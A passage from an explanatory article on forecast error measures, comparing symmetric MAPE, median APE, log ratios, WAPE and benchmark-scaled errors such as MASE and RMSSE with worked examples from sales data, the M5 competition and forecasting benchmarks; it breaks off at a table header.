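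The total is also much easier to forecast. In a typical month it moves by 7% of its average level, compared with 32% for the median customer. Last year's pattern is a good guide to a smooth seasonal total but not to a customer's erratic spending.

The baseline's rank starts to fall while the groups are still large. When Islam and Mohammed sorted all 5,779 customers by size into five groups of more than a thousand each and forecast each group's total, the baseline dropped from 2nd to 14th of 19 by median WAPE. With 625 groups of about nine customers, it ranked 16th. When they assigned customers to groups at random, the baseline fell more gradually, from 2nd to 6th, 10th, 15th and finally 16th as the number of groups rose.

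The baseline's low rank is more certain than its high rank on the total. It ranked 23rd in 1,992 of 2,000 random redraws of the customers. The rank on the total is based on a single series and 22 overlapping test periods, and in the grouping experiment the baseline ranked 5th rather than 1st on the total by RMSSE.

Islam and Mohammed repeated the test on monthly sales from the public M5 data, comparing a similar baseline with six simple methods. The baseline ranked first of the seven on the market total but last across about 30,000 product-store combinations, where the other six methods were all significantly better. On 304 smoother series of Australian tourism data, it again went from first to last, but only one of the six was significantly better. That fits the explanation, since smooth series leave less for aggregation to cancel.

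The direction of the reversal depends on which methods are compared. In the original M5 competition, the best entries were sophisticated models trained on all the series together. They beat the simple benchmarks by the widest margins on the most aggregated totals, and by only a few per cent on individual products.

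## Do symmetric, median, logarithmic and volume-weighted versions repair the percentage error?

These versions partly repair the percentage error. The table shows the results of four alternatives on the forecasts for groups A and B, whose pooled MAPE was 21.75%. The last column gives the best forecast under each measure for the lognormal quantity used earlier, which has a median of 1 and a mean of 1.13.

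| Measure | Calculation | Groups A and B | Best lognormal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | Mean of absolute error / actual | 21.75% | 0.78 |
| Symmetric MAPE | Mean of absolute error / average of actual and forecast | 17.9% | 1.00 |
| Median APE | Middle value of absolute error / actual | 12.5% | 0.95 |
| Log accuracy ratio | Root mean square of ln(forecast / actual) | 0.254 | 1.00 |
| WAPE | Total absolute error / total actual | 3.8% | 1.00 |

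All four reward a higher forecast than MAPE does, but none of them rewards the mean.

### Symmetric MAPE

Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, trace the symmetric version to J. Scott Armstrong, who objected in 1985 that only a forecast that is too high can miss by more than 100%. Armstrong's "adjusted MAPE" divides each error by the average of the actual and the forecast:

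sMAPE = 100 × mean of 2|y − f| / (y + f)

A forecast of zero now scores 200%, and the score of a very high forecast approaches 200% but never exceeds it. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by y shows that the score depends only on the ratio f/y. Forecasting double the actual value and forecasting half of it get the same score. For an actual value of 100:

| Forecast | Absolute percentage error | Symmetric version |
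|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 110 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 150 | 50% | 40% |
| 200 | 100% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 | 900% | 163.6% |

Hyndman's post on Hyndsight traces the formula's history. In 1986, Flores proposed a measure equal to half of Armstrong's. In 1993, Makridakis proposed nearly the same measure as Armstrong's, without crediting him, and named it the symmetric MAPE. Makridakis and Hibon then used it in the M3 competition, a successor to the M-competition, and published the results in 2000.

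The versions of the symmetric MAPE differ in how they treat negative numbers. Armstrong's version uses y + f in the denominator, Makridakis's 1993 version uses |y + f|, and the version in a 2004 working paper by Chen and Yang uses |y| + |f|. If the actual value y is 10 and the forecast f is −11, the three scores are −4,200%, 4,200% and 200%. Armstrong's version would rank this forecast above a perfect one, which scores 0. All the M3 data were positive, but some of the forecasts were not, so the choice of version affected the results. Hyndman could not reproduce the published scores with any of the three.

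The name "symmetric" is also disputed. In *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, Goodwin and Lawton (1999) objected that the measure treats equal errors above and below the same actual value differently. In the table, a forecast 50 too high scores 40% and a forecast 50 too low scores 66.7%, whereas MAPE gives both 50%. Hewamalage and colleagues say sMAPE is arguably even less symmetric than MAPE. That depends on the comparison, since sMAPE is symmetric for ratios and MAPE for differences, and no measure that divides by a quantity of this kind can be symmetric for both.

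*A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) calls sMAPE significantly biased towards large forecasts. For an actual value of 100, the absolute percentage error is at most 50% for forecasts from 50 to 150, while the symmetric version is at most 50% for forecasts from 60 to 167. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this bias may suit fields where forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high.

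Forecasting high does not always improve the expected sMAPE. Suppose the actual value is equally likely to be 50 or 150. Forecasts of 50 and 150 both have an expected sMAPE of 50%, while the mean, 100, does worse at 53.3%. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to pick one of the possible outcomes, but no reason to prefer one over the other. On the die from the earlier section, the best forecast is 4, with an expected sMAPE of 46.2% against 47.1% for the mean of 3.5. *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (Kolassa, 2026) reports that when the actual values are counts, the best forecast under sMAPE is always a whole number.

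Zeros remain a serious problem. If the actual value is zero, the fraction becomes 2f/f, so every positive forecast scores 200%. For a month with no sales, forecasts of 8 and 8,000 copies score the same. If the forecast is also zero, the fraction is 0/0, and analysts need an explicit convention, as Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) point out in *Phorecaster 365*, a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting.

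In the lubricant series, sales were zero in eight of the 12 test months. If 0/0 counts as no error, forecasting zero every month gives an sMAPE of 200% in the four months with sales and 0% in the rest, for an average of 66.7%. Forecasting some sales every month gives an average of at least 133%, even if the forecasts for the four months with sales are perfect, because each of the eight months without sales scores 200%. Under this convention, forecasting zero is always best when more than half of the actual values are zero, and it can be best when fewer are. Kolassa concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it.

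Some authors modify the denominator again. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) sets a minimum of just over 0.5 for the sum of the actual and the forecast, because values near zero in its data made sMAPE unstable. With a minimum of 0.5 and the usual factor of 2, a forecast of 0.2 for a zero actual scores 80% instead of 200%, but a forecast of 8 still scores 200%. The minimum also makes the score depend on the unit of measurement. Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, proposes another version for series with many zeros or large values. In the same issue of *Foresight*, Kolassa responded by calling for simulations to show how any error measure behaves in a variety of situations.

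Replacing MAPE with sMAPE may change very little if the actual values stay well above zero. Kazemzadeh and Naderi report averages of 10.09% for MAPE and 9.71% for sMAPE on synthetic daily sales ranging from 16 to 268 units. They do not treat these figures as evidence of their models' accuracy, but given the formulas, the two averages should be close for errors of this size.

The mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE), described earlier as a smoother form of capping, also limits each error. *Predicting Mutual Funds' Performance using Deep Learning and Ensemble Techniques* (2022) credits it to Kim and Kim (2016). Like MAPE, MAAPE favors low forecasts, because a forecast of zero scores at most 0.79 (the arctangent of 1), while a forecast that is too high can approach 1.57. If the actual value is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the expected score is 0.29 for a forecast of 50 and 0.55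 for a forecast of 100.

### Median absolute percentage error

The median APE keeps the ordinary percentage errors but takes their middle value instead of their mean:

median APE = median of 100 × |y − f| / y

A few extreme errors have little effect on the median absolute percentage error (APE). When the publisher forecast eight copies of the atlas for April and sold one, the atlas's MAPE rose from 23.3% to 192.5%. The median APE is 25% with or without April, and it would still be 25% if the publisher had forecast 8,000 copies.

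The median's insensitivity to extreme errors also hides serious failures. Suppose one method misses by 5% on six products and by 300% on five others, while a second method misses by 8% on all 11. The first method has the lower median APE (5% against 8%) but a much higher MAPE (139% against 8%). Ranking the methods by median APE would mislead a company that has to stock all 11 products.

Armstrong and Collopy recommend the median APE for selecting the most accurate method when many series are available. It is less useful for tuning a model, because halving the largest errors leaves the median unchanged unless some of them fall below it.

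Medians are also awkward to combine across subgroups. Group A has a median APE of 3.5% and group B has one of 40%. The average of these medians is 21.75%, but the median of all four errors is 12.5%. A reader needs the individual errors to find the pooled median, but can calculate the pooled RMSPE from the group scores if every group has the same number of errors.

The best forecast under this measure is the one that gets half of the outcomes within the smallest possible percentage error. An error of at most t, written as a fraction below 1, means that the actual value lies between f/(1 + t) and f/(1 − t). The forecaster therefore looks for the smallest t for which such a range holds half of the probability. For a lognormal quantity with median m, the answer is

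f = m / cosh(0.674 × σ),

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With m = 1, this gives 0.95 for σ = 0.5 and 0.81 for σ = 1. The corresponding forecasts for MAPE are 0.78 and 0.37, so the median APE removes most of the downward pull but not all of it.

### The logarithm of forecast over actual

A forecaster who thinks in ratios can score the ratio directly:

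log accuracy ratio = ln(f / y) = ln f − ln y

The log ratio is zero for a perfect forecast, 0.69 for a forecast of double the actual value and −0.69 for a forecast of half, so the last two errors are equally large. Small errors closely match those from sMAPE. For example, a forecast 20% too high scores 18.2% on sMAPE and has a log ratio of 0.182. Unlike sMAPE, the log ratio has no limit on its size, so forecasting close to zero is no longer a safe choice. A forecast of 1 for an actual value of 1,000 has an absolute percentage error of 99.9%, slightly below the 100% for a forecast of double the actual value, but its log ratio is −6.9.

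The log ratio doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, because the unit cancels in f/y. The MAPE of logged death rates does, and it changed when the rates were converted from deaths per person to deaths per thousand.

The usual summary squares the log ratios and averages them. To find the constant forecast that minimises this average, write a for ln f. The average is then

mean of (a − ln y)² = a² − 2a × mean of ln y + mean of (ln y)².

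Its slope with respect to a is 2a − 2 × (mean of ln y), which is zero when a equals the mean of ln y. Undoing the logarithm gives

f = exp(mean of ln y) = (y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ)^(1/n),

the geometric mean of the actual values. For outcomes of 50 and 150, the best forecast is √(50 × 150), or 86.6. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, proves the corresponding result for regression, where least squares on the log ratio produces a model that predicts the geometric mean. He counts this as an advantage over MAPE, because a model that minimises MAPE doesn't predict any simple statistic, which makes it harder to analyse.

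In simulations with multiplicative errors, where the scatter grows with the size of the quantity, Tofallis found the log ratio far superior to MAPE for choosing between models. These conditions favour the log ratio, because taking logarithms turns multiplicative errors into additive ones with constant scatter. The result is weaker evidence for data whose scatter is already the same at every level.

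Tofallis describes the log ratio as free of MAPE's bias towards low predictions. This is true if "unbiased" means that errors balance as ratios, but the log ratio favours forecasts at the geometric mean, which is below the ordinary mean whenever the outcome varies. For the publisher whose median month is 1,000 copies (σ = 0.5), expected demand is about 13,600 copies a year. The publisher would print 12,000 under the log ratio, which is much better than the 9,300 under MAPE but still too low.

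Small groups also keep their influence. In the two-group example, group B has less than 1% of the volume but accounts for 99% of the mean squared log ratio.

The log ratio requires both numbers to be positive, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The usual extension for epidemic counts, which often include weeks without cases, adds 1 to both:

ln((f + 1) / (y + 1))

If no cases occur, a forecast of zero now scores 0, a forecast of 8 scores 2.2 and a forecast of 80 scores 4.4. Unlike sMAPE, this version distinguishes small errors from large ones. For counts in the thousands, the added 1 barely changes the ordinary log ratio.

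The forecast that minimizes squared error on log(y + 1) is the geometric mean of y + 1, minus 1. For weekly case counts of 0, 0, 0 and 15, that forecast is 1, although the mean is 3.75. A health service that planned for one case a week would expect 4 cases over the four weeks instead of 15.

Adding 1 also brings back the dependence on units. Suppose a city of a million people has 20 cases and the forecast was 40:

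| Unit | Actual | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Cases per 100,000 people | 2 | 4 | 0.51 |
| Cases per 1,000 people | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Whole cases are a natural unit for counts. For rates, the analyst has to choose the unit or the constant, and that choice determines how much weeks with low rates affect the score.

### WAPE

WAPE adds up the errors and the actual values before dividing:

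WAPE = 100 × (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)

The absolute errors for groups A and B are 20, 55, 2 and 3, which total 80. The actual values total 2,115, so the WAPE is 80/2,115, or 3.8%. Dividing both totals by n gives the MAE over the mean actual value, hence the name MAD/mean ratio. WAPE is also the average of the absolute percentage errors weighted by the actual values, which is why Prestwich and colleagues list "weighted MAPE" as another name for it.

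WAPE is defined even if some actual values are zero, as long as the total of the actual values is positive. Large groups now dominate the measure instead of small actual values. Group A accounts for 75 of the 80 units of error, so a perfect forecast for group B would lower the WAPE only from 3.8% to 3.5%. *Error measures* suggests that a company could weight the percentage errors by a product's cost or margin if volume is a poor guide to its importance.

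WAPE also loses some of the independence from units that was the reason for using percentages. It adds the actual values of different series together, so each series' unit affects its weight. If group B's figures are in packs of 100 tablets and someone records them in tablets instead, every percentage error stays the same but WAPE rises from 3.8% to 16.0%.

As with RMSPE, the order of averaging matters. Kazemzadeh and Naderi warn that the average of the WAPEs of individual series is not the pooled WAPE. The two-group example gives three different results:

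| Calculation | WAPE |
|---|---|
| Pool all four errors | 3.8% |
| Average the two groups (3.6% and 33.3%) | 18.5% |
| Average the two horizons (2.2% and 5.2%) | 3.7% |

Averaging over groups gives large and small groups equal weight again. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend reporting both the average over series and the pooled figure, because the first describes a typical series and the second describes total error relative to total volume.

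Some authors call a measure of this kind MAPE. Huard, Garnier and Stoltz (2020), in *Hierarchical robust aggregation of sales forecasts at aggregated levels in e-commerce*, forecast weekly sales for the online retailer Cdiscount. At the most detailed level, with 3,004 product categories, 45% of the weekly values were zero, so they could not use the ordinary MAPE. They divided each week's total absolute error by that week's total sales, averaged the results over 52 weeks and called this the MAPE. These are their scores six weeks ahead:

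| Level | "MAPE" |
|---|---|
| Total sales | 11.7% |
| 53 families | 18.3% |
| 570 subfamilies | 22.2% |
| 3,004 subsubfamilies | 32.1% |
| All levels together | 21.1% |

Sales at every level add up to the same weekly total, so the figure for all levels is the average of the other four. Huard and colleagues describe the 32.1% as comparable to MAPEs in retail distribution. The comparison is reliable only if those MAPEs use the same weighting, because an ordinary MAPE gives a category with tiny sales as much influence as the largest one.

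Over a large set of forecasts, the total in the denominator hardly depends on any one outcome. Minimising WAPE is then the same as minimising the total absolute error, and the best forecast is the median. (On a single forecast, WAPE is just the absolute percentage error, so in very small test sets some of MAPE's preference for low forecasts remains.)

For products that rarely sell, the median can be useless as a forecast. *Error measures* gives the example of daily sales that follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.05, 0.3 or 0.6, where the median is zero in every case. At a mean of 0.6, predicting zero every day gives a long-run WAPE of 100%, while predicting the true mean gives 110%. A shop choosing by WAPE would pick the forecast of zero and stop stocking a product that sells about four times a week.

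## Do errors scaled by a simple benchmark forecast compare groups better?

The measures so far divide an error by a level, such as the actual value or total sales, so they ignore how hard the series was to forecast. Chen and colleagues give the example of a stock price model with an average error of only 1.3%. Repeating the previous day's price would have been slightly more accurate, because the price moved by about 1.2% on an average day.

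Scaled and relative errors divide a forecast's error by the error of a simple benchmark, usually the naive forecast. The units cancel, as they do in a percentage error, and a series that changes a lot from one period to the next gets a larger denominator than a steady one.

### Three ways to divide by a benchmark

Write e for the error of the forecast and e* for the benchmark's error on the same date. The mean relative absolute error (MRAE) and its geometric version (GMRAE) divide date by date:

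MRAE = mean of |e| / |e*|

GMRAE = geometric mean of |e| / |e*|

MASE and RMSSE use one denominator for the whole series, the average error of the naive forecast on past data. With T past values,

MASE = MAE / Q, where Q = (|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + …) / (T − 1)

RMSSE = √(mean of e² / mean of the squared past changes)

The relative MAE compares two averages over the same test dates:

relative MAE = MAE of the forecast / MAE of the benchmark

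In the seasonal version, with m periods per seasonal cycle (12 for monthly data), Q is the average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the T − m dates that have a value m periods earlier.

| Measure | When it breaks down |
|---|---|
| MRAE | The benchmark is exactly right on any date |
| GMRAE | As for MRAE, and one perfect forecast makes the whole score zero |
| MASE, RMSSE | All past values are equal (in the seasonal version, every past season is identical) |
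| Relative MAE | The benchmark is exactly right on every test date |

The publisher's two books show how the results can differ. The naive forecasts were 950 copies a month for the novel and 12 for the atlas. Suppose also that over the past year, monthly sales changed by an average of 140 copies for the novel and 5 for the atlas.

| | Novel | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute errors of the publisher | 100, 50, 200 | 2, 5, 4 |
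| Absolute errors of the naive forecast | 50, 300, 150 | 2, 8, 4 |
| Ratio on each date | 2.00, 0.17, 1.33 | 1.00, 0.63, 1.00 |
| MASE | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Relative MAE | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The atlas has the better MASE, but the novel has the better relative MAE because its sales moved more in the test months than in the past year, which made the naive forecast easier to beat. Over all six dates, the MRAE is 1.02, slightly worse than the benchmark, while the GMRAE is 0.81, clearly better.

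### Why dividing date by date is fragile

Percentage errors become extreme when an actual value is close to zero, but many series stay well away from zero. A relative error divides the forecast's error by the benchmark's error, which is usually centred on zero, so tiny denominators are common. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, their ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. This is why *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* objects that relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance.

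The geometric mean reduces the influence of large ratios, and Armstrong and Collopy recommended GMRAE partly for that reason. But it also favours a method that is occasionally almost exactly right. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) compares a method whose errors have heavy tails (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom) with one whose errors are normal and have the same variance. The two have the same RMSE in the long run, but the GMRAE is about 0.69 in favour of the heavy-tailed method. When that method's RMSE is 10% higher than the other's, the GMRAE still favours it, at 0.76.

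Chen and colleagues propose replacing each ratio with |e| / (|e| + |e*|), which lies between 0 and 1. They average these values and convert the average, b, back into a ratio, b / (1 − b). For the two books this gives 0.86. If both errors on a date are zero, they set its value to 0.5, so the date counts as a tie.

### The case for MASE

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the standard measure in 2006. It works with data that include zeros and negative values, and it penalizes forecasts equally for being too high or too low by the same amount. Franses supports the proposal because scaled errors suit the usual tests of equal forecast accuracy.

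The lubricant series, on which MAPE fails, shows the calculation. Over the 24 months before the test period, the 23 month-to-month changes in sales, ignoring sign, add up to 58 units, so Q is 58/23, or 2.52. Sales in the last of those months were zero, so the naive forecast is zero for all 12 test months. Sales in the test months totaled six units, so the naive forecast's MAE is 6/12 = 0.5 and its MASE is 0.5/2.52 = 0.20.

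The naive forecast itself has a MASE well below 1 because the test year was less volatile than the two years before it. A MASE below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a method beat the naive forecast over the test period. Showing that requires scoring the naive forecast on the same dates.

Scaling has a further advantage when groups differ in size. If counts follow a Poisson distribution with a constant mean m, a forecaster who knows m has an expected squared error of m. The naive forecast's error is the difference between two independent counts, so its expected squared error is 2m. In the long run,

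RMSSE = √(m / 2m) = 0.71

whatever the value of m. MASE is also close to 0.71 unless counts are very low: it is 0.70 at a mean of 1 but 0.96 at a mean of 0.3. Scaled errors thus largely remove the noise floor that makes small groups look badly forecast. Real series also have trends, seasons and shocks, so their floors still differ, but not simply because one group is larger.

### What the denominator assumes about the past

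Chen and colleagues point out that MASE assumes a stable typical change from one period to the next. epftoolbox, a software library for forecasting electricity prices, gives an example where this assumption fails. If the past data contain price spikes and the test data don't, the MASE is lower than it would be if the two datasets were swapped.

The horizon also matters because Q is based on one-step-ahead forecasts. If a series follows a random walk, the naive forecast's average error h periods ahead is √h times its one-step error, so its own MASE is about 2 at four months and 3.5 at twelve. Hyndman and Koehler therefore interpret a MASE of 2 to mean that a method's errors are about twice the naive forecast's past one-step errors, not necessarily that the method is worse than the naive forecast at that horizon.

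The choice of m can change the result even more. Suppose a product sells about 100 units every summer half-year and 200 every winter half-year, and each figure differs by an average of 5 from the same half-year a year earlier. With m = 1, Q is about 100 and an error of 10 gives a MASE of about 0.1. With m = 2, Q is 5 and the same error gives a MASE of 2. sktime's *mean_absolute_scaled_error* uses m = 1 by default. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) sets m to 4 for weekly data, which compares each week with the one four weeks earlier rather than the same week last year.

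MASE also has a small-denominator problem. If a product sold 20 copies in every month of the past year except one in the middle, when it sold 21, its Q is 2/11, or 0.18. If the next forecast is 25 and sales are 20 again, the absolute percentage error is 25%, but the MASE is 27.5. One such series could dominate an average over dozens of ordinary ones.

### Averaging the ratios

One of Davydenko and Fildes's two objections to MASE is that its denominator can be small. They find this especially in short series, where a few months with little change can make the benchmark's error tiny.

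Their other objection is to the arithmetic mean. Across several series, MASE is the average of the ratios of each series' MAE to its Q, weighted by the number of forecasts. If a method halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2 and their mean is 1.25, so the benchmark appears better. But if the two methods switch roles, the ratios are 2 and 0.5 and the mean is again 1.25, so each method looks 25% worse than the other.

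The geometric mean of the error ratios 0.5 and 2 is 1, whichever method is the benchmark. Ranking methods by geometric mean also gives the same order for any benchmark. If A and B are two methods' errors on a series and C is the benchmark's, then (A/C) / (B/C) = A/B, and the benchmark's errors also cancel when we divide one method's geometric mean by the other's.

This objection applies mainly when someone compares a MASE with 1. Two methods scored by MASE on the same series share the same denominators, so the measure doesn't favour either as a benchmark. The geometric mean also isn't right for every purpose. If both series start with an error of 10 copies, halving one and doubling the other raises the total from 20 to 25, so 1.25 is the correct ratio for a publisher who pays for each copy.

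Davydenko and Fildes recommend the average relative MAE, which they calculate as follows:

1. For each series, divide the method's MAE by the benchmark's MAE on the same test dates.
2. Take the logarithm of the ratio and multiply it by the number of forecasts in the series.
3. Add up the results, divide by the total number of forecasts and undo the logarithm.

A result of 0.90 means that the method reduces the MAE by 10% on average. Actual values can be zero and individual forecasts can be perfect, but both MAEs must be above zero in every series. With only one forecast per series, the measure becomes GMRAE and has the same faults. Davydenko and Fildes found that the resulting bias was negligible with more than four forecasts per series. Chen and colleagues add that one huge error can still distort the MAE of an individual series.

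### A test on product forecasts

Davydenko and Fildes tried the measures on the data from 412 household and personal care products described earlier. Software produced a statistical forecast one month ahead, and the company's experts then changed 69% of these forecasts. The question was whether the changes helped. Each cell gives the score before and after the experts' adjustment:

| Measure | Raised forecasts | Lowered forecasts | All adjusted forecasts |
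|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% | 47.9% → 56.9% |
| Median APE | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% | 25.0% → 20.0% |
| MAE / mean sales | 0.37 → 0.42 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.37 |
| MASE | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.96 → 0.90 |
| GMRAE | 1.00 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 0.70 | 1.00 → 0.86 |
| Average relative MAE | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.71 | 1.00 → 0.90 |

The experts made the forecasts worse overall as measured by MAPE, but reduced the error by 10% as measured by the average relative MAE. This improvement is statistically significant in Davydenko and Fildes's later chapter on the same data, including for just the forecasts the experts raised.

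MAPE gave that result because it understates the value of raising a forecast and overstates the value of lowering one. Raising a forecast tended to help when demand turned out high and to hurt when it turned out low, so MAPE divides the gains by large numbers and the losses by small ones. Within a product, the average rank correlation between the improvement and actual demand was 0.47 for raised forecasts and −0.44 for lowered ones.

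The same distortion affects RMSPE more strongly. Davydenko and Fildes note that a 2010 study by Franses and Legerstee used RMSPE to judge experts' adjusted forecasts and concluded that they were no better than the model's. That study used different data, so the measure may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

On these data, MASE and the average relative MAE differ much less from each other than either does from MAPE, so the switch from percentages to a benchmark matters more than the choice of mean. The experts do better overall on both measures, and the results differ only on whether raising forecasts helped slightly or not at all.

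### The M5 competition's weighted score

The organisers of the M5 competition had to combine 42,840 series of Walmart sales, ranging from one product in one store to the company total. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) explain in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that they chose RMSSE over MASE because many series consist mostly of zeros. Absolute errors are smallest for forecasts near the median, which can be zero, and the competition was meant to reward forecasts of average sales.

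For the lubricant series, a constant forecast of 0.5 units a month, the average of the test year, has a MASE of 0.26, which is worse than the 0.20 for a forecast of zero. But the 0.5 forecast has the lower RMSSE, because that measure favors forecasts of the mean.

The organisers started each denominator at the product's first sale. Counting the empty months before launch would add a run of zero changes and shrink the denominator. For a product that went on sale halfway through the data, including those months would make the RMSSE about 41% too high (a factor of √2).

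They then weighted each series by its dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training data. The 12 levels of aggregation have equal weight, since the sales at every level add up to the same total. The company total gets one-twelfth of the weight, as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. RMSSE adjusts for scale, and the weights separately reflect each series' importance to the company. Of the 5,507 teams, only 48% beat the naive forecast on this score and 36% beat the seasonal naive forecast.

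### How benchmarks of pretrained models combine scores

Pretrained forecasting models learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Researchers compare them across many datasets, so the averaging method strongly affects the published rankings.

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) includes 23 datasets with about 144,000 series, split into 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length. According to *t₀* (2026), which presents a pretrained model, the benchmark scores point forecasts by first dividing each series' error by the seasonal naive forecast's error on that series' past data, as in MASE. It then divides the score for each combination by the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same test, and takes the geometric mean of the 97 ratios. *This Time is Different* (2025), which tests models on data from monitoring computer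 systems, also uses both divisions.

The second division corrects for a test period that is more or less volatile than the past. For a single series, the past error cancels, leaving the relative MAE. For a dataset with many series, the past errors remain as weights. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a related benchmark that gives models extra context, describes the two averaging steps as an arithmetic mean of MASE within each of its 78 groups, followed by a geometric mean across the groups. A steady series with a tiny past error can therefore still dominate its group, but the geometric mean limits its effect on the overall score.

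When every combination has equal weight, a few series can count for more than thousands of others. In GIFT-Eval, 22 series recorded every ten seconds appear at three forecast lengths and account for six of the 97 combinations, while all 24,000 quarterly series account for one.

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, avoid repeating a dataset at several horizons because the results would be correlated. They use 100 tasks and report a skill score:

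skill score = 1 − geometric mean of (model's error / seasonal naive error)

If a model's ratios on three tasks are 0.5, 0.8 and 2, their geometric mean is 0.93 and the skill score is 7%. The arithmetic mean is 1.1, which would make the model look 10% worse than the benchmark.

A perfect forecast on a single task would make the geometric mean zero and the skill score 100%, so Shchur and colleagues keep every ratio between 0.01 and 100. Even then, a model that is perfect on one task and ties with the benchmark on the other 99 gets a skill score of 4.5%. They also report the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model has the lower error. The win rate ignores the size of each win and changes when someone adds a model, so neither figure is enough alone. To check whether a lead depends on a few tasks, they resample the tasks 1,000 times and recalculate both figures for each pair of models.

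*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the same two figures, but its benchmark is the last observed value, without a seasonal pattern. This choice cannot change the ranking of its models, except through the limits on extreme ratios. It changes the skill scores, however, so a score of 20% in *WhatIf-Bench* is not the same improvement as a score of 20% in fev-bench.

### One denominator for every method

Scaled scores are comparable only if every method has the same denominator, and Islam and Mohammed report getting this wrong. Their company forecasts each customer's spending by blending the three methods that had the lowest RMSSE for that customer in earlier tests. Their first analysis found the blend substantially worse than always using the company's baseline.

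The blend's root mean squared error (RMSE) had mistakenly been divided by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE, while every other forecast's had been divided by the seasonal naive forecast's RMSE. An MAE is never larger than the RMSE of the same errors, so the mistake inflated only the blend's score. With the correct denominator, the blend averaged 0.724 against 0.946 for the baseline and won 77% of 5,832 comparisons.

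On those figures, inflating the blend's score by 31% is enough to eliminate its advantage. Using the MAE would inflate the score by 25% if the benchmark's errors were normally distributed, and by more for spending with occasional large jumps. Islam and Mohammed note that the wrong result did not look absurd, so a plausibility check would not have caught it.

The same inconsistency can arise without a coding error. According to the epftoolbox documentation, models fitted to different lengths of history have different values of Q if Q is calculated from each model's own fitting data. A blend of such models has no single fitting period from which to calculate Q. Researchers can avoid these problems by using one Q per series for all methods, or by using the relative MAE, whose denominator is calculated from the shared test dates.

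### What a planner loses

Dividing a forecast's error by a naive forecast's error gives a ratio that doesn't show how large the miss was, either in units or as a percentage. The publisher's relative MAEs of 0.70 for the novel and 0.79 for the atlas look similar, but the average misses were 117 copies and 3.7 copies. A relative MAE of 0.8 could describe a steady product with errors of 1% or an erratic one with errors of 80%.

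A good ratio can also reflect a weak benchmark. On a series that grows by 10% every month, the naive forecast is always too low, and almost any method that follows the trend will beat it easily.

*How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?*, an article for practitioners, treats the business impact of an error as a separate question, since a company may tolerate large errors when inventory costs little. To decide how many spare copies to print, the publisher needs each book's MAE or RMSE in copies, in addition to any ratio used to compare the books.

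## How often does the choice of measure change which method wins?

The faults of MAPE and RMSPE matter to someone choosing a forecasting method only if they change which method comes first. In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) describe a standing disagreement between statisticians, who want measures with good statistical properties, and practitioners, who want ones that are easy to explain, and ask whether the choice matters at all. Several studies have scored the same forecasts with more than one measure, and their results suggest that the choice often doesn't matter when series stay well above zero and one method is clearly better.

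### Armstrong and Collopy's experiment

Armstrong and Collopy used forecasts from the M-competition to rank 11 methods on 90 annual series and 13 methods on 101 quarterly series by six measures. Four of the measures were RMSE, MAPE, the median APE and "Percent Better", the share of forecasts that beat the naive forecast. The other two were GMRAE, which is based on the ratio of each error to the naive forecast's error, and the median of those ratios.

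A reliable measure should rank the methods in much the same order on one sample of series as on another. To test this, Armstrong and Collopy used five groups of 18 annual series and five groups of 20 or 21 quarterly series, each with a similar mix of economic and demographic data. They ranked the methods separately in each group and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of groups. A correlation of 1 means the methods ranked in the same order in both groups, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The table shows the average over the ten pairs.

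| Measure | Average | 1 year ahead | 6 years ahead | 1 quarter ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Median relative error | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| GMRAE | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Median APE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| RMSE | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.13 |

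RMSE did worst on average, but results varied with data frequency and forecast horizon. MAPE was about as reliable as Percent Better on the quarterly series, but the least reliable of the six measures on forecasts six years ahead. GMRAE did well on annual data and poorly on quarterly data.

Armstrong and Collopy estimated that MAPE would need 49 annual series, and RMSE 170, to be as reliable as Percent Better is with 18. These figures are doubtful because the formula behind them depends on the number of items ranked, here 11 methods, and Armstrong and Collopy entered the number of series instead.

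They also compared the measures with one another, using forecasts one year ahead:

| Rankings compared | Correlation, 18 series | Correlation, 90 series |
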